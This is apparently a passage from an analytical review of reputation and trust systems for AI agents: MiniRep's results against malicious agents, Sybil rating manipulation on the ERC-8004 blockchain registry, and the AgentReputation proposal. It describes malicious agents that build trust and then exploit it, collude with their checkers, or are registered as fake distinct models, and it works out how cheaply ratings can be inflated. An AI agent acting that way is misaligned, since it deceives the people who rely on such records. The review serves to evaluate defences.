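| MiniRep | 61.95% | 78.15% | 21.16% | 33.94% |
| Beta | 54.37% | 73.87% | 19.59% | 34.87% |
| EigenTrust | 42.01% | 77.92% | 12.42% | 28.53% |
| TrueSkill | 48.56% | 71.01% | 17.79% | 33.61% |
| Majority vote | 43.75% | 51.75% | 10.71% | 27.89% |

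On MATH, MiniRep beat all seven alternatives in 84 of the 112 conditions, but much of this lead has little to do with resisting attacks. Without any attack, MiniRep scored 66.75% and beta 55.25%. The attacks lowered MiniRep's score by 4.8 percentage points and beta's by only 0.9, so MiniRep's lead shrank from 11.5 points to 7.6. The main benefit may come from having a trained model judge the answers before the vote. The other reputation methods got that model's judgments only after each task, too late to change the answer.

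The comparison also put the older methods at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues ran the beta reputation system without discounting older evidence. They had no ratings between agents to give EigenTrust, so they gave it the same evidence about each agent as if it came from every rater. They didn't test which parts of MiniRep were responsible for its results.

MiniRep's advantage was smaller elsewhere. On programming, it was barely ahead of EigenTrust, and a plain majority vote beat it by 79.50% to 77.75% when no one attacked. With teams of weak models on MATH, beta was slightly better under attack. In eight programming tests in which malicious agents first built up a reputation, MiniRep beat the best alternative five times, by one to three tasks out of 100, tied twice and lost once.

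An investigator can't rely on MiniRep's flags to identify malicious agents. The system flagged between 9% and 36% of malicious answers, depending on the tasks and the attack. On programming tasks, it flagged 9% of malicious answers and 5% of honest ones in tests with the five kinds of attack used to train its small models. At those rates, if three in ten answers are malicious, more than half of the flags fall on honest answers. MiniRep can still protect the team's answer because it gives poor answers less weight, whether or not the agent meant harm.

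The limit on clones' combined weight has one most important assumption, which is that the system knows which agents share a model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a registry could supply this information. But if an operator registers three clones as three different models, they can have a combined weight of 3 instead of 1.11. Writing style might expose some false registrations, though models from different developers can be hard to tell apart. The limit also applies to honest agents, so three copies of the best model on the team count for little more than one.

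MiniRep also assumes that agents keep their identities, that malicious agents always submit an answer, and that everyone sees the same answers. Its 30% cap on suspects equals the share of malicious agents in the tests, but a real operator wouldn't know that share. Although Zhang and colleagues designed the system for debates, the agents in the tests didn't debate. Each method combined the same stored answers, so the experiments don't show what happens when a malicious agent persuades the others beforehand.

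### A public registry for agents

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public records of AI agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026. It defines an identity registry, which gives each agent a number and links it to a description of its services, a reputation registry for ratings, and a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work.

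Anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operators can rate it without showing that they ever used it. An agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and ratings attach to the agent's number, so a buyer could acquire a good record that somebody else earned.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They found no validation registry operating on those blockchains.

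| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
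| Typical cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as Sybils if their accounts got their first money from the same source, directly or through a chain of accounts. A shared source suggests that one operator controls the accounts but doesn't prove it, since unrelated customers of one cryptocurrency exchange might share a source too. Some of the behaviour is harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts then did nothing more. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings of only 312 agents.

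Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues think the largest groups were automated. They did not measure whether anyone lost money because of the flagged ratings.

Manipulating a score is cheap. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings that average *m* on a scale of 0 to 100. To lift the average to 90, an attacker needs

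*n*(90 − *m*)/(100 − 90)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two. The median agent needed only one, at a cost of less than six cents on any of the three blockchains. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating.

Lowering a score can be just as easy, because the registry accepts ratings far outside the 0 to 100 scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would lower that average to 0.

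The standard warns that unfiltered ratings, such as those in this raw average, are open to Sybil attacks. It requires users to choose whose ratings to count and expects other services to rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that those services did not yet exist. They recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, proof of a real transaction with each rating, and a limit on the influence of accounts funded from the same source. They also want more influential ratings to cost more.

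These changes would make manipulation more expensive but wouldn't end it. An attacker can control a median by supplying about half of the ratings. At Base's prices, matching the 1,552 ratings of the most-rated agent would cost about $4. An attacker can also produce proof of a transaction by paying its own agent. It can hide the common source of its money by funding its accounts through different exchanges.

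### Separate records and collateral

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a more demanding record for agents that do software work. Each entry states the task, how the result was checked, how strong that check was, and whether a dispute followed. Every agent has a separate reputation card for each type of work. A policy engine uses the cards to assign tasks, decide what an agent may access, and choose how closely to check its work. The detailed evidence is kept in ordinary storage, while a blockchain holds fingerprints of it so that no single operator can alter or delete entries unnoticed.

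In an example from the AgentReputation paper, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only 10 security audits, which were checked by automated scanners. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers found 85% of its audits successful. A single overall score would rank the first agent higher. For an audit of software that handles $10 million, AgentReputation ranks the second higher because it ignores the debugging records and gives more weight to expert review.

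Keeping a separate card for each kind of work makes it harder for an agent to earn trust on easy tasks and then exploit it on a valuable one, but it also leaves less evidence on each card. With 30 audits and an 85% success rate, the second agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%. An agent also starts with no record whenever it takes up a new kind of work, and Chishti and colleagues, who report no experiments, leave open how newcomers should get their first tasks. They also warn that agents may collude with the people or programs that check them, and that there is no standard way to measure how strong a check is.

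The proposal also requires agents to put up collateral, which they can lose for poor work or misconduct. This could deter an agent that plans to cheat once and disappear, but only if the collateral is large. If an agent could steal the whole $10 million and would lose its collateral only half the time, the collateral would have to exceed $20 million to make the theft unprofitable. Few honest agents could afford that. Someone also has to determine which agent was at fault before taking its collateral, and a mistake would cost an innocent agent's owner money as well as damage the agent's record.
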